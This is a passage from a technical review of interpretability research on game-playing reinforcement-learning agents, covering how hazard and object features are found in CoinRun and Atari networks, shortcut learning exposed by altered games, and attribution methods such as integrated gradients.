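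In the CoinRun agent, the method gave reasonable pictures for the first layer and featureless clouds of colour for the later ones. To fix this, the researchers varied the size of the shifts, penalized extreme colours, changed the quantity the method maximizes, and maximized directions instead of single channels. They also retrained the agent on a version of the game with randomly generated artwork, and on images with added noise. None of this noticeably improved the pictures.

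Their explanation is that CoinRun doesn't require much visual skill. If only saws contain a certain small arrangement of grey pixels, the network can recognize saws from that arrangement alone. This works on every image the game draws, but the visualization method can produce images that strongly activate the unit and look like nothing in the game.

If this is right, the label "saw detector" is accurate only for images from the game. A unit could respond to every saw and nothing else in normal play, and still be detecting a few pixels that a new saw design would lack.

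### What the same method found in Atari agents

Synthesized images worked a little better on Atari agents. *An Atari Model Zoo* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2018) released agents trained on 55 Atari games by seven algorithms, along with software for inspecting them. Each agent sees the last four frames in grey, at 84 by 84 pixels, and most of the agents have the same arrangement of three convolutional layers. The researchers synthesized images for a few units in a DQN agent and in an agent trained with Rainbow, a more elaborate version of DQN.

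In Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road, one Rainbow unit's image appeared to show the lanes. In Pong, the images contained vertical lines and small ball-like objects. Such and colleagues caution that these resemblances need further checking.

The most relevant image for hazards comes from Seaquest. Rainbow estimates the probability of each of many possible amounts of future reward, so its first output unit represents the probability of a very poor result. Such and colleagues recognized the submarine's location and the seabed in an image that maximizes this unit, rather than the many sharks one might expect. A similar image for the DQN was not interpretable at all.

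They also used two simpler tools. One plays a video of the game next to the activity of every unit, and the other finds the patches of real game images that activate a unit most strongly. In an agent trained with Ape-X, another descendant of DQN, they used the video to spot a unit in the third convolutional layer that followed the player's submarine. The patch finder confirmed that this unit responded most strongly to submarines. They found no comparable unit in agents trained with evolutionary algorithms, whose activity seemed to spread over more units.

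They came closest to finding a danger detector in Rainbow's Seaquest agent. One first-layer filter responded to anything that flashes on and off, including the oxygen meter when it is nearly empty and sometimes the submarine shortly before its air runs out. A third-layer unit responded most when the submarine was blinking and about to explode for lack of oxygen. The player loses a life when the oxygen runs out, but this isn't a hazard in the sense used here, because the player doesn't die by touching anything.

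Such and colleagues report no unit that detects an enemy. This is weak evidence that the agents had none, because the study was meant to demonstrate software and its synthesized images cover only the first three or four units of a layer. Still, their model zoo does not support the idea that Atari agents generally contain enemy detectors.

Real patches also made the synthesized images understandable. The image for the oxygen-related unit contained objects that blink between frames, and the patches showed which game situation the blinking corresponded to. The researchers couldn't interpret another Rainbow unit's synthesized image on its own, but the patches showed that the unit responded most when the submarine was near the surface.

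### Reading the units from real frames

The CoinRun researchers also used images from actual play, which they call dataset examples. This approach avoids the unnatural images that other methods can produce. They combined it with a way of grouping channels, in four steps.

The first step was to let the agent play and save a few thousand observations, spaced well apart in time. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so without the spacing, frames from one long wait beside a saw could dominate the sample.

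Second, they passed each observation through the network and recorded the activity of layer 2b's 32 channels at every position in the layer's grid. They stacked these values into a table A with one row for each position in each observation and one column for each channel. The table doesn't record where in the image each row came from.

Third, they applied non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates the table as a product of two smaller ones:

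A ≈ WH, with no negative numbers in W or H

With k directions, H has k rows and 32 columns. Each row is one direction, and its entries give each channel's contribution to it. W has k columns and one row for every row of A, and its entries give the strength of each direction at each position. The algorithm searches for the W and H that make WH as close to A as possible.

Allowing only non-negative numbers suits this layer because the network sets negative activity to zero. It also helps keep the directions readable, because they can only add to each other and never cancel, so each tends to represent something present in the image. The directions turned out to be close to single channels, so a researcher examining channels one by one would have found much the same features.

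Finally, for each direction, the researchers found the positions where it was strongest and displayed the patch of the observation around each one. For variety, they limited how many examples could come from the same position. Then they looked at the patches and wrote a label for the direction.

With 16 directions, the result was mostly scenery. The labels include left and right ends of platforms, walls of different lengths, a step, edges and corners of boxes, edges of the screen and the coin. Three of the 16 labels mention a hazard:

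- "buzzsaw obstacle"
- "buzzsaw obstacle or platform"
- "agent or enemy moving right"

"Buzzsaw obstacle" is the only label that names just a hazard. A direction for enemies moving left appeared only when the researchers factorized each unit's contribution to the value function instead of its activity. This method favours units that matter to the prediction.

The labels also don't mention lava or chasms, although falling into either is fatal. The network may still detect them. Four of the directions have labels that mention only the end of a platform, which is often where a chasm starts. The network may represent a chasm by its edges, in which case a researcher looking for a "lava unit" would miss it.

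Factorization can miss hazard features in other ways too. A channel that is active over safe ground and inactive when a saw appears carries information about saws, but its strongest examples would all show safe ground. The method also favours common patterns because they account for most of the numbers in the table, so a rare hazard might not get its own direction.

### When one direction detects several things

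A direction that responds to both the agent and enemies moving right can still help the policy avoid enemies, because later layers can tell the two apart by position. The agent always appears at the centre of a CoinRun image, so activity anywhere else comes from an enemy.

It is less clear how the network detects that an enemy is moving right, since a single image doesn't contain motion. Enemies in this version of the game come in several designs, but all have a white trail, which may also show which way the enemy is moving. An "enemy" direction could therefore respond mainly to the trail. The study doesn't test enemies without trails or trails without enemies, which would settle the question.

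The researchers found that some directions respond to unrelated things in different parts of the image. They made a second kind of display that shows, for each position, the observation that most activated the direction there. For the coin direction, it showed coins on the right and a white square in the top left corner. The square is part of the speed indicator and is white when the character runs right at full speed. The left half of the display was mostly blank because coins never appear there.

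So "coin" is only part of what this direction detects. The same could be true of a hazard direction, like the imaginary channel described earlier that responds to both saws and the speed display. An ordinary collection of top examples can hide this, because if coins activate the direction more than the white square does, every example will show a coin.

### Why the strongest examples mislead

The study's lead researcher later pointed out a mislabelled hazard of this kind in comments on the goal experiments of Langosco and colleagues. All the top examples for the "buzzsaw obstacle or platform" direction contain saws, but in recordings of the agent playing, the direction is often active at platforms without saws.

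This can happen even if the direction responds only weakly to saws. Suppose it responds strongly to the end of a platform, and slightly more when there is a saw on the platform. Its strongest responses will then all come from platforms with saws, even though nearly all of its activity in ordinary play comes from platforms without them. Someone who looked only at the top examples would call it a saw detector.

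*Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) shows that the problem goes beyond games. It compares several measures of how selective a unit is in image classifiers such as AlexNet, and finds that some common ones give misleadingly high results. One is precision, the share of a unit's strong responses that belong to one class of object. Another compares the unit's average activity for the class that activates it most with its average for everything else. When used as detectors, the most selective units missed many of the objects, responded to many images without them, or both. The paper concludes that such networks do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers.

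That conclusion may be too strong for CoinRun, which has far fewer kinds of object than a photograph collection and draws each of them in only a few ways. But the test itself applies just as well. It uses all frames, including those in which the unit is only weakly active, and sorts them into four groups:

- A hit is a frame with a saw in which the unit is active.
- A miss is a frame with a saw in which the unit is quiet.
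- A false alarm is a frame without a saw in which the unit is active.
- A correct rejection is a frame without a saw in which the unit is quiet.

Here is an invented example. Channel 12 of an imaginary agent has the label "saw", and its 50 strongest responses all come from frames with saws. A researcher then takes 10,000 frames, of which 1,000 contain a saw, and counts the channel as active whenever it exceeds some threshold:

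| Threshold (invented data) | Hits, of 1,000 | Misses | False alarms, of 9,000 | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 900 | 100 | 2,700 | 25% | 0.39 |
| High | 200 | 800 | 4 | 98% | 0.33 |

At the low threshold, the channel catches 90% of the saws, but three out of four alarms are false. At the high threshold, an alarm almost always means a saw, but the channel misses 80% of them. The F1 score combines precision P with the hit rate R:

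F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A perfect detector scores 1. This channel scores below 0.4 at both thresholds, even though its top 50 examples look perfect. Its 98% precision at the high threshold would also look impressive on its own.

In a game, researchers can get the correct answers for such a test from the program, which stores the position of every object. They can also check that the unit is active at the saw's position, not just somewhere in the same frame. Ideally, they would compare pairs of frames that differ only in whether the saw is there. Saws stand on the ground in particular kinds of places, so a unit that detects those places would otherwise score fairly well without responding to saws.

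*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) does a similar analysis of an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. It measures precision, recall and F1 for individual channels and compares them with directions from sparse autoencoders. For features related to actions, single channels scored an average of 5.9 percentage points higher in F1. Every interpretable direction the autoencoders found was already present in some channel.

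Sokoban has no enemies, so this isn't direct evidence about hazards. But it shows that testing channels against the true state of a game is practical, and that single channels in a game-playing network can be good features. The CoinRun study doesn't report hit rates or false-alarm rates for its saw and enemy directions. Its main quantitative check was to remove directions and count deaths, which tests whether the agent needs a direction, not how selectively the direction responds.

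### The diversity hypothesis

The CoinRun researchers proposed the "diversity hypothesis" to explain why this agent had interpretable features. It holds that such features tend to arise at a given level of abstraction if and only if training is diverse enough at that level.

The "only if" half makes sense because an agent that can memorize its training levels doesn't need a general saw detector. The researchers don't expect the "if" half to hold strictly. For example, a varied background might never lead to a background detector, because the background doesn't affect the reward.

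To test the hypothesis, they trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels, two for each number. They tested each agent on unseen levels, and identified eight features in each by factorizing contributions to the value function. Two researchers then independently judged how interpretable the features were, by whether a feature consistently focused on the same objects and whether its effect on the value function made sense. This table gives the range over both agents and, for the ratings, both researchers:

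| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features judged interpretable | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 62–64% | 4–53% | 20% |
| 300 | 67–68% | 6–23% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 73–75% | 10–21% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 24–45% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97–98% | 54–90% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 75–90% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 70–96% | 84% |

Both columns rise overall, but at different points. Between 100 and 1,000 levels, agents became noticeably better at new levels, while their features became no more interpretable. An agent can therefore improve at unfamiliar levels for a while without developing features that people can name. Between 3,000 and 30,000 levels, the average rating more than doubled, while the share of unseen levels completed rose by only about 9 percentage points.

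Agents trained on few levels also seemed to use different information. One agent trained on 100 levels had a value function that rose smoothly through each level, as if the agent had memorized how many steps remained. The features behind this prediction responded mainly to irrelevant background objects. The agent completed nearly all of its training levels, avoiding the saws in them without much sign of a saw detector.

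The ratings are the weak part of the experiment. The two researchers disagreed most about one agent trained on 100 levels. One judged 52.5% of its features interpretable, and the other judged 8.75%. Both rated the same features, so nearly all of the range among agents trained on 100 levels comes from the raters, not from differences between the agents.

The researchers acknowledge other problems. The raters weren't told how many levels an agent had trained on, but they could partly guess it from the smoothness of its value function. The raters also stopped once the trend seemed clear, which could exaggerate it. The researchers describe the results as mainly illustrative and the hypothesis as highly unproven.

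These ratings are also imperfect evidence for hazard detectors because they measure more than selectivity. They depended on whether a feature's effect on predicted value made sense, as well as whether it focused on the right objects. A channel that responded perfectly to saws could therefore get a poor rating if it had an odd effect on the value function.

It also doesn't separate diversity from generalization, because more training levels increase both. One awkward result comes from the failed attempts at synthesizing images, where randomly generated artwork made training more visually diverse but didn't improve the images. The researchers suggest that diversity may have to be judged relative to what the task requires. An agent can ignore most of the variety in the artwork if a simple cue still identifies each object.

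The Atari agents had no randomly generated levels, but the submarine in Seaquest moves all over the screen during play, so even one game contains plenty of variety in its position. The submarine unit therefore may not be a counterexample. It is difficult to test whether training was "diverse enough" because nobody has a measure of diversity that applies to both games.

Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal (2024) later studied a coarser kind of structure in Procgen games. In *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games*, they added a module to a PPO agent that maps each state to a point on a plane and assigns it to a cluster. In Ninja, a platform game similar to CoinRun, the clusters grouped situations with a similar meaning even when the images looked different. Fifteen people watched clips from the clusters in Ninja, Jumper and FruitBot and rated three statements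 about how interpretable the clusters were. The average ratings were all above 4 out of 5, except for two of the statements about FruitBot.

These clusters support the idea that agents trained on varied levels organize what they see in ways that people can understand. They don't identify any hazard features, because each cluster describes a whole situation and not the units that respond to one object in it. Zhang and colleagues also trained the module together with the agent, which they acknowledge makes the clusters tighter, so some of the order in the network may come from the module.

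### Testing agents in altered games

Training on many levels makes an agent less likely to memorize them. The agent may still take another shortcut by relying on something that always accompanies a hazard, such as the white trail behind each CoinRun enemy. Researchers can test for this by changing the game after training so that the hazard and the cue appear separately.

Much of this work on Atari uses HackAtari, a tool that changes a game's memory while the game runs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) describes more than 224 variations across more than 33 games. Most simplify the game, so a human player should do at least as well as before. In Kangaroo, for instance, HackAtari can stop the monkeys from appearing.

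Simplified games are useful because they rule out the most obvious explanation for a bad result, that the game got harder. If an agent responds to monkeys only by dodging them, removing them can't make the game harder for it. An agent that does worse without them must have been relying on them in some other way, perhaps as a cue for when to move, or else the unfamiliar scene has disrupted it. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2025 work found systematic drops in performance among standard agents on simplified games.

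The best-understood case is Pong. The computer's paddle follows the ball, so its height is a good guide to the ball's height, and agents learn to use the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, tested this with a "lazy" opponent that stops moving while the ball travels towards the agent, and with an invisible opponent. They compared PPO agents that received the game in different forms. Scores run from −21 to 21:

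| What the agent receives | Normal game | Lazy opponent | Invisible opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary grey images | 21.00 | −4.38 | not reported |
| Images of the objects only, without background | 21.00 | 20.00 | 21.00 |
| White boxes in place of objects | 21.00 | 11.25 | 21.00 |
| Boxes coloured by type of object | 21.00 | 8.25 | 21.00 |
| A separate image for each type of object | 21.00 | 12.44 | 21.00 |
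| A list of object positions and properties | 21.00 | −21.00 | −20.88 |

All six agents played perfectly under normal conditions, so no one could have detected the shortcut from their scores. A saliency map might have revealed it, but only if the person reading the map didn't dismiss the highlight on the opponent.

The last row matters most for hazard detection. The agent in that row received the ball's position directly, so it didn't have to detect anything, but it still lost every point against the lazy opponent. So a failure in an altered game doesn't show that an agent lacks a detector for the relevant object. The agent may have accurate information about the object and ignore it in favour of something else.

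A CoinRun agent that runs into redesigned saws might no longer detect them, or it might detect them and fail at a later step. Recording activity along the activation direction that responded to the original saws would distinguish the two. If the direction is inactive near the new saws, it was responding to some detail of the old design. If it stays active while the agent dies, the problem lies elsewhere in the network.

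Researchers can also find such a shortcut by inspecting the network, without altering the game. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) describes a small Pong network that takes six numbers as input: the heights of both paddles and the ball's position and velocity. Training penalized connections, and the resulting network could still score a perfect 21. It had so few connections that the researchers could identify the flaw that altered games had already revealed. The agreement between the two methods is encouraging, although this network is much simpler than a convolutional one.

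### Shortcuts around real hazards

River Raid, another game that Blüml and colleagues used, is more relevant to hazard detection than Pong, which has no enemy that kills on contact. In River Raid, the player flies a plane up a river and crashes on touching the bank. Four of their agents saw only the moving objects, with the river removed from the image. These agents scored about 7,900 to 8,200 points in the normal game, slightly more than the 7,849 scored by the agent that could see the river.

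In a variation called Linear River, the four agents whose images omitted the river fell to between 2,705 and 2,932 points, while the agent with ordinary images fell only to 6,689. The four had probably learned where the banks were without seeing them, either by remembering the course or by inferring it from the positions of ships and other objects. Their avoidance worked well until the river changed. No unit in these agents could have detected the river bank directly, because the bank was not in their input.

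In Ms. Pac-Man, an agent that saw every object as a plain white box scored 4,833, compared with 3,174 for one that saw ordinary images. White boxes hide the difference between dangerous ghosts and edible blue ones, so the agent apparently didn't need to see that difference in each frame to play well. It may have inferred which ghosts were dangerous from their movements, or done well enough by treating all ghosts alike. An agent that saw the objects' real appearance scored 5,880, which suggests that appearance helps.

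Removing the background made agents more robust to changes in colour but not to changes in how objects behave. In Freeway, performance dropped a lot when the cars behaved differently. The cars knock the chicken back instead of killing it, so they are hazards only in a loose sense. Agents seem to have learned when gaps in the traffic appear as well as what a car looks like. A unit could therefore respond correctly to every car in the altered game and the agent could still mistime its crossing.

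Position is another thing that agents can tie a response to. Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on lists of objects in 13 Atari games. Some received each object's position on the screen, and others received its position relative to the player:

Δp = p(object) − p(player)

With screen positions, an enemy just to the player's right produces different numbers at every place on the screen, so the agent has to learn to dodge it again and again. With relative positions, the numbers are always the same. The researchers then tested the agents in altered games that they had not trained on, and measured the share of performance that each one kept:

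(score in altered game − lowest possible score) / (score in original game − lowest possible score)

The agent given relative positions lost 4% and the one given screen positions lost 30%, although their networks were identical and both received the exact position of every object. As in Pong, the difference came from how easily the agent could learn a general response, not from whether it detected the object.

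CoinRun's images are centred on the character, so its agents see where things are relative to the character. A saw two steps ahead always appears at the same place in the image. This may help explain why the CoinRun agent dealt with new levels so well. It is another reason to be careful about applying the CoinRun results to Atari agents, which see the whole screen from a fixed viewpoint.

JAXtari, a 2026 framework, makes altered games easier to build. It rewrites more than 45 Atari games from scratch so that researchers can change their artwork and rules directly, for example by turning bonuses into penalties. HackAtari can only change what the game keeps in its memory, which in practice often means switching something off. In a first test of JAXtari on 15 games, PPO agents trained on the normal versions mostly did worse in the altered ones. Some of the changes alter the task itself, however,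 so a lower score doesn't always mean that the agent used a shortcut.

The most useful change for studying hazard features would be to swap the artwork of an enemy and a harmless object without changing how either behaves, then record whether a supposed enemy unit responds to the object that looks like the enemy or the one that behaves like it. Researchers would have to train new agents for this, because Delfosse and colleagues warn that small differences between simulators prevent existing agents from transferring. This is a small obstacle, since training an agent from images for 100 million steps takes less than an hour on one graphics processor.

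## How much a detected hazard lowers predicted success

A channel can respond to every saw on the screen without affecting any of the network's outputs. To measure a response's effect, researchers use attribution, which divides an output among the hidden units that produced it. The 2020 CoinRun study applied attribution mainly to the critic's output, a time-discounted probability of finishing the level. An attribution of −0.10 to a saw response therefore means that the response lowers the predicted chance of success by ten percentage points.

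### Dividing the prediction

The method splits the network in two at a chosen layer. For an image x,

V(x) = F(A(x))

where A is the network up to and including that layer and F is everything after it. A(x) is a list a of activations, with one number for each channel at each position. A simple attribution multiplies each activation by the slope of F:

aᵢ × ∂F(a)/∂aᵢ

This uses the slope at the current activations only, and the slope may have been quite different when the unit was less active. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed a method called integrated gradients that averages the slope along a path. They applied it to a network's inputs, and the CoinRun researchers applied it to layer 2b, where they had found the object features. All the activations start at zero and rise together to their actual values:

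IGᵢ = aᵢ × ∫₀¹ ∂F(αa)/∂aᵢ dα

At α = 0, every activation in the layer is zero, and at α = 1, the activations are those the image produces. In practice, the CoinRun researchers averaged the slope at ten points, α = 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.

The attributions add up to a meaningful total. As α grows, F(αa) changes at the rate Σ aᵢ ∂F(αa)/∂aᵢ. Integrating this rate from 0 to 1 gives the total change in F, and integrating it term by term gives the attributions, so

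Σ IGᵢ = F(a) − F(0) = V(x) − F(0)

F(0) is the critic's output when all the layer's activations are zero. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a starting point where the output is close to zero, such as a black image for an image classifier, so that the attributions account for nearly the whole output. In CoinRun, however, F(0) was of the same order as the average value, so the attributions mostly explain why one frame's prediction is higher or lower than a typical one.

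Most real frames contain walls and platform edges that activate some channels, so a layer with no active channels doesn't represent a safe level. An attribution of −0.10 to a saw therefore may not equal the change in value from deleting the saw from the game.

### A worked example

Suppose that a layer has only two units, with coin activity c and saw activity s, and that the rest of the network computes

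F = 0.9 + 0.05c − 0.2 max(0, s − 0.5)

Saw activity lowers the value only when it exceeds 0.5. In a frame with c = 1 and s = 1, the value is 0.9 + 0.05 − 0.10 = 0.85. When both units are inactive, the value is 0.90, so the change to explain is −0.05.

The coin's slope is 0.05 along the whole path, so its attribution is +0.05. The saw's slope is zero over the first half of the path and −0.2 over the second half. The average is −0.1, so the saw's attribution is −0.10.

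| Method | Coin | Saw | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | +0.05 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| Gradient times activation | +0.05 | −0.20 | −0.15 |

Gradient times activation gives twice the saw's actual effect because it treats the final slope as if it had applied from the start. It can also underestimate an effect. Sundararajan and colleagues give the function 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so gradient times activation attributes none of the change to x, even though x caused all of it. A critic could behave like this when death is already certain, since more saw activity can't lower the value any further, and even a saw that made death certain would then get an attribution of zero.

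### Where the division is arbitrary

In the worked example, the coin and the saw act separately. When two features interact, the attributions depend on the method as well as the network. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function min(x₁, x₂) with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3. Integrated gradients give all the credit to x₁, which sets the minimum at every point on the integration path. A method based on Shapley values gives each variable half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these results somewhat subjective.

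The same problem arises with saws, because the danger from a saw depends on the character's speed. If a critic lowered its value estimate by the smaller of two activations, one for a saw feature and one for a speed feature, one method could attribute the whole drop to the saw while another split it equally between the two features.

The 2017 paper also argued that integrated gradients is the only method of its kind with certain desirable properties. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that later work found counterexamples to the paper's uniqueness claims. They give four other lists of properties, each of which singles out the method, but this doesn't settle whether a researcher should want those properties.

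*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) covers methods, including integrated gradients, whose attributions add up to the total change in output and treat separate features separately. It proves that for reasonably flexible models, these attributions can be no better than random guessing at showing how the output would respond to a change in one feature. We therefore can't assume that a positive attribution means more of the feature would raise the output, or that a zero attribution means the output would stay the same.

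Suppose the value in the worked example instead falls by 0.15 as saw activity rises from 0 to 0.6, then climbs by 0.05 as activity rises from 0.6 to 1. The saw's attribution is still −0.10, but a little more saw activity would now raise the value.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times. For the CoinRun agent, this would mean setting the saw activity in a frame to a range of levels and recording the critic's output at each. This would take little compute because the network is small. Attribution is still useful for finding which of the many activations are worth testing.

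### Factorizing attributions

Layer 2b produces more than ten thousand activations per frame, so the researchers grouped the attributions using the same non-negative matrix factorization they had applied to the activations.

The factorization requires nonnegative values, but attributions can be negative. The researchers therefore separated the positive and negative parts, flipped the sign of the negative parts, and stacked them as extra rows. A direction is then a mixture of channels that can raise the value in one place and lower it in another.

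This method's four directions correspond to saws, coins, enemies moving left, and a combination of the agent and enemies moving right. Three of the four involve a hazard, compared with three of the 16 directions based on activity.

The difference arises because different entries are large in each table. Suppose, in an invented example, that a platform-edge channel has an activity of 5 and an average slope of 0.001, and a saw channel has an activity of 2 and an average slope of −0.05. In the activity table, the edge's entry is 2.5 times as large as the saw's. In the attribution table, the entries are 0.005 and −0.10, so the saw's is 20 times as large in magnitude. Factorization is fitted to reproduce the large entries, so with few directions available, it uses them for edges in the activity table and for saws in the attribution table.

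However, this method selects features that affect the critic's output, so it can miss a channel that responds to hazards but feeds only the actor.

### Good news and bad news

The researchers built an interface that plays back a recorded episode with two maps beside each frame. They call positive attributions "good news" and negative ones "bad news". Each has its own colour, and a larger patch means a stronger attribution. A coin on the right of the screen usually shows up as good news and an enemy as bad news.

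The raw attributions were very concentrated. In one example frame, ten combinations of position and direction accounted for more than 80% of the total attribution, ignoring signs. This fits the researchers' suggestion that the network recognizes objects from small arrangements of pixels. They blurred the maps so that people could judge the strength of an attribution by its area, though this made the maps somewhat less spatially precise.

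"Bad news" is measured relative to the silent layer, not the previous frame, so a saw can remain bad news for many frames while the value stays steady. The term covers delay as well as danger, and the maps don't distinguish the two.

### False detections

The interface also helped the researchers understand sudden errors in the value function. They looked for these errors with generalized advantage estimation, which compares how an action turned out with what the critic had predicted. It starts from the error at each step,

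δ = r + γV(next state) − V(current state)

and adds the errors of later steps with steadily shrinking weights. An unusually high or low result means that something unexpected happened or that the critic's prediction was off.

In one case, predicted success fell from 94% to 85% for a single step when the saw direction responded to the character, which was grey-blue and crouching against a mottled background. A real saw was also in the frame, but most of the effect came from the character. In another case, predicted success rose from 95% to 98% for one step when a curved yellow-brown shape in the background appeared next to a wall and activated the coin direction.

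The researchers call these errors hallucinations and say they were too brief to affect the agent's behaviour. While it lasted, the false saw lowered the critic's predicted chance of success from 94% to 85%. This is a large drop, about what the critic should predict if the character suddenly faced an extra 10% risk of death.

These cases came from a search for extreme errors, so they don't show how often false detections happen. The explanation of the false saw also depends on attribution, which behaved oddly in that frame. Most features had substantial positive and negative attributions at once, and a significant part of the total lay outside all the directions. The researchers have no good explanation for this, but they suggest that the features may interact in more complicated ways than usual, and that unusual frames have little influence on the directions because the factorization weights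 every frame equally.

A direct test would be to redraw the same frame with the game's beige or green character, or with a plain background. If the value returned to about 94%, the colours would be the likely cause.

### A saw hidden behind an enemy

The researchers examined a few of the trained agent's rare failures step by step. In one, the character was in mid-air when an enemy moved in front of a saw and hid it. The agent steered too far to the right, and the saw came back into view too late for the character to avoid it.

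The saw wasn't visible in the image, so the saw feature could not have detected it. The agent has no memory, so a saw from a moment ago affects its next action only if it is still visible. An agent with memory could in principle have kept track of the saw.

The false saw lasted one step and did no harm, while the hidden saw killed the character. Timing probably explains much of the difference. The left and right buttons have less effect in mid-air, so an error made during a jump is harder to correct.

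Two other failures did not involve a missed hazard. In one, the agent pressed down to delay a jump, which made the character step off a box and onto an enemy. In the other, the platform the character was going to land on moved below the edge of the image, and the character didn't travel far enough to reach it. The researchers say that failures are often due to the agent's lack of memory, and that an unlucky draw from the action probabilities commonly contributes. They chose these examples by hand, so we can't tell from them how many deaths each cause accounts for.

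### Hazards that raise the predicted value

Attributions usually had the expected sign. In one frame, however, the saw direction had a positive attribution at one position and a negative one right next to it. Taken literally, this means that part of the saw response raised the predicted chance of success and another part lowered it.

The researchers' best guess is collinearity: some features occur together so regularly that training can't separate their effects. Their example is coins and long walls, which both appear at the end of every level. Suppose the value should rise by 2% when the end comes into view. A network could add 1% for the coin and 1% for the wall, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. Both networks are equally accurate in training because the two objects always appear together, but in the second network the wall lowers the value even though it is a sign of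 success.

The two networks would differ at a wall without a coin, where the first would add 1% to predicted success and the second would subtract 1%. The critic that Langosco and colleagues studied was an extreme case because it responded to the end of the level and showed no discernible response to the coin.

Neighbouring positions are even more closely linked than coins and walls, because a saw covers several pixels and tends to activate adjacent cells together. The network could add 4% at one cell and subtract 5% at the next, for a net effect of −1%, so it would be safer to add up the attributions over the whole saw before interpreting the sign. In the researchers' example, the two cells were towards the left of the image, which usually shows ground that the character has already crossed. A saw there is no longer much of a threat, so it would make sense for the attributions to cancel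 out. This is speculation, and removing that saw from the frame would test it.

A weak attribution is also ambiguous, as the CoinRun study's lead researcher noted in his comments on the experiments of Langosco and colleagues. If the coin direction has less attribution in an altered game, the direction may be less active there, or the critic may be less sensitive to it. Recording the direction's activity would show which explanation is right, as it would for redesigned saws.

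### Predicted value and the choice of action

A saw can lower the predicted value without changing what the agent does, for example if the saw is still far ahead and the best action is to keep running right. Conversely, if two platforms lead to the coin and are equally long and safe except for a saw on one of them, the saw may affect which platform the agent takes without changing its chance of success.

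*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) makes this distinction precise by separating an agent's behaviour, the outcome of that behaviour, and predictions of the outcome. In its example, a car follows road signs that give the direction and distance to its destination. The car receives a reward of −1 for each move and 10 for arriving. At the first junction, both turns lead to the destination by equally long routes, so the expected total reward is 8 either way. If the car follows the direction when it is visible and otherwise turns at random, seeing the direction raises the probability of turning right from 0.5 to 1. The direction therefore gets a credit of 0.5 for the action and none for the outcome.

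The second junction is more like a hazard, because a wrong turn takes the car off the map and ends the episode. The direction on the sign raises the expected total there from 4 to 9. The distance on the sign doesn't affect this car's turns, but an observer could still use it to predict the total.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023) points out that attributing a value function explains its prediction, not the agent's performance. A hazard's contributions to the two can have opposite signs, so the same saw-detecting channel can lower predicted success and help the agent succeed. Hiding a saw from the critic alone should raise the predicted chance of success, so the saw's value attribution is negative. Hiding it from the actor alone should make the agent die more often, so the actor's information about the saw contributes positively to success.

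In the CoinRun agent, the actor and critic share every layer but the last, so features that matter to the critic are at least available to the actor. This may not hold for agents with separate networks. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, compared shared and separate networks in PPO agents trained on Procgen games by measuring the information in the last shared or separate layers. With separate networks, information about which action the agent had taken between two frames was 23% higher in the actor and 48% lower in the critic than with a shared network. Information about which training level the agent was in was 20% lower in the actor and 35% higher in the critic.

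Garcin and colleagues' results suggest that a critic separate from the actor may rely more on recognizing the level and less on the objects that determine the next move, though they did not look for hazard features. Finding a saw feature in such a critic would be little evidence of how the actor avoids saws.

### Attributing the action itself

Integrated gradients work for any output, including the nine numbers that the CoinRun network turns into action probabilities. Looking at one of these numbers alone can mislead, however, because adding the same amount to all nine leaves the probabilities unchanged. The difference between two outputs avoids this problem, since

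z(jump) − z(right) = log [π(jump) / π(right)]

where z is an output and π a probability. A saw response that adds 1.5 to this difference makes jumping about 4.5 times as likely relative to running right.

Bloom, in *Decision Transformer Interpretability*, used such differences to study obstacle avoidance in a small grid world. The agent has to reach a green square while obstacles move at random, and walking into an obstacle or a wall ends the episode with a reward of −1. The network is a decision transformer trained on episodes recorded by a PPO agent. It receives a target reward and the current observation, and predicts the action that fits the target. The transformer has no critic, so an obstacle can't affect its action through a predicted value.

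Bloom removed some of the network's nonlinear steps so that its outputs would be a sum of contributions from its components. He then calculated how much the square in front of the agent directly adds to the preference for moving forward over turning right. The observation describes each square with code numbers for its object and colour, and the contribution is 0.27 times the object code minus 0.742 times the colour code:

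| Square in front | Object code | Colour code | Contribution to moving forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 1 | 0 | +0.27 |
| Wall | 2 | 5 | −3.17 |
| Obstacle | 6 | 2 | +0.14 |
| Goal | 8 | 1 | +1.42 |

This part of the network strongly discouraged walking into walls but slightly favoured walking into obstacles. The agent avoided obstacles mainly because of one of the network's two attention heads, components that combine information from different parts of the input. When the target reward was high, this head discouraged moving forward, and the agent hit obstacles when Bloom disabled the head. At a target of −1, the agent no longer avoided obstacles, so an obstacle's effect on the action could depend on the target.

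Bloom describes this work as a proof of concept rather than rigorous evidence. The grid world is also much simpler than CoinRun, because the input directly encodes what is in each square, so the network doesn't have to recognize anything from pixels.

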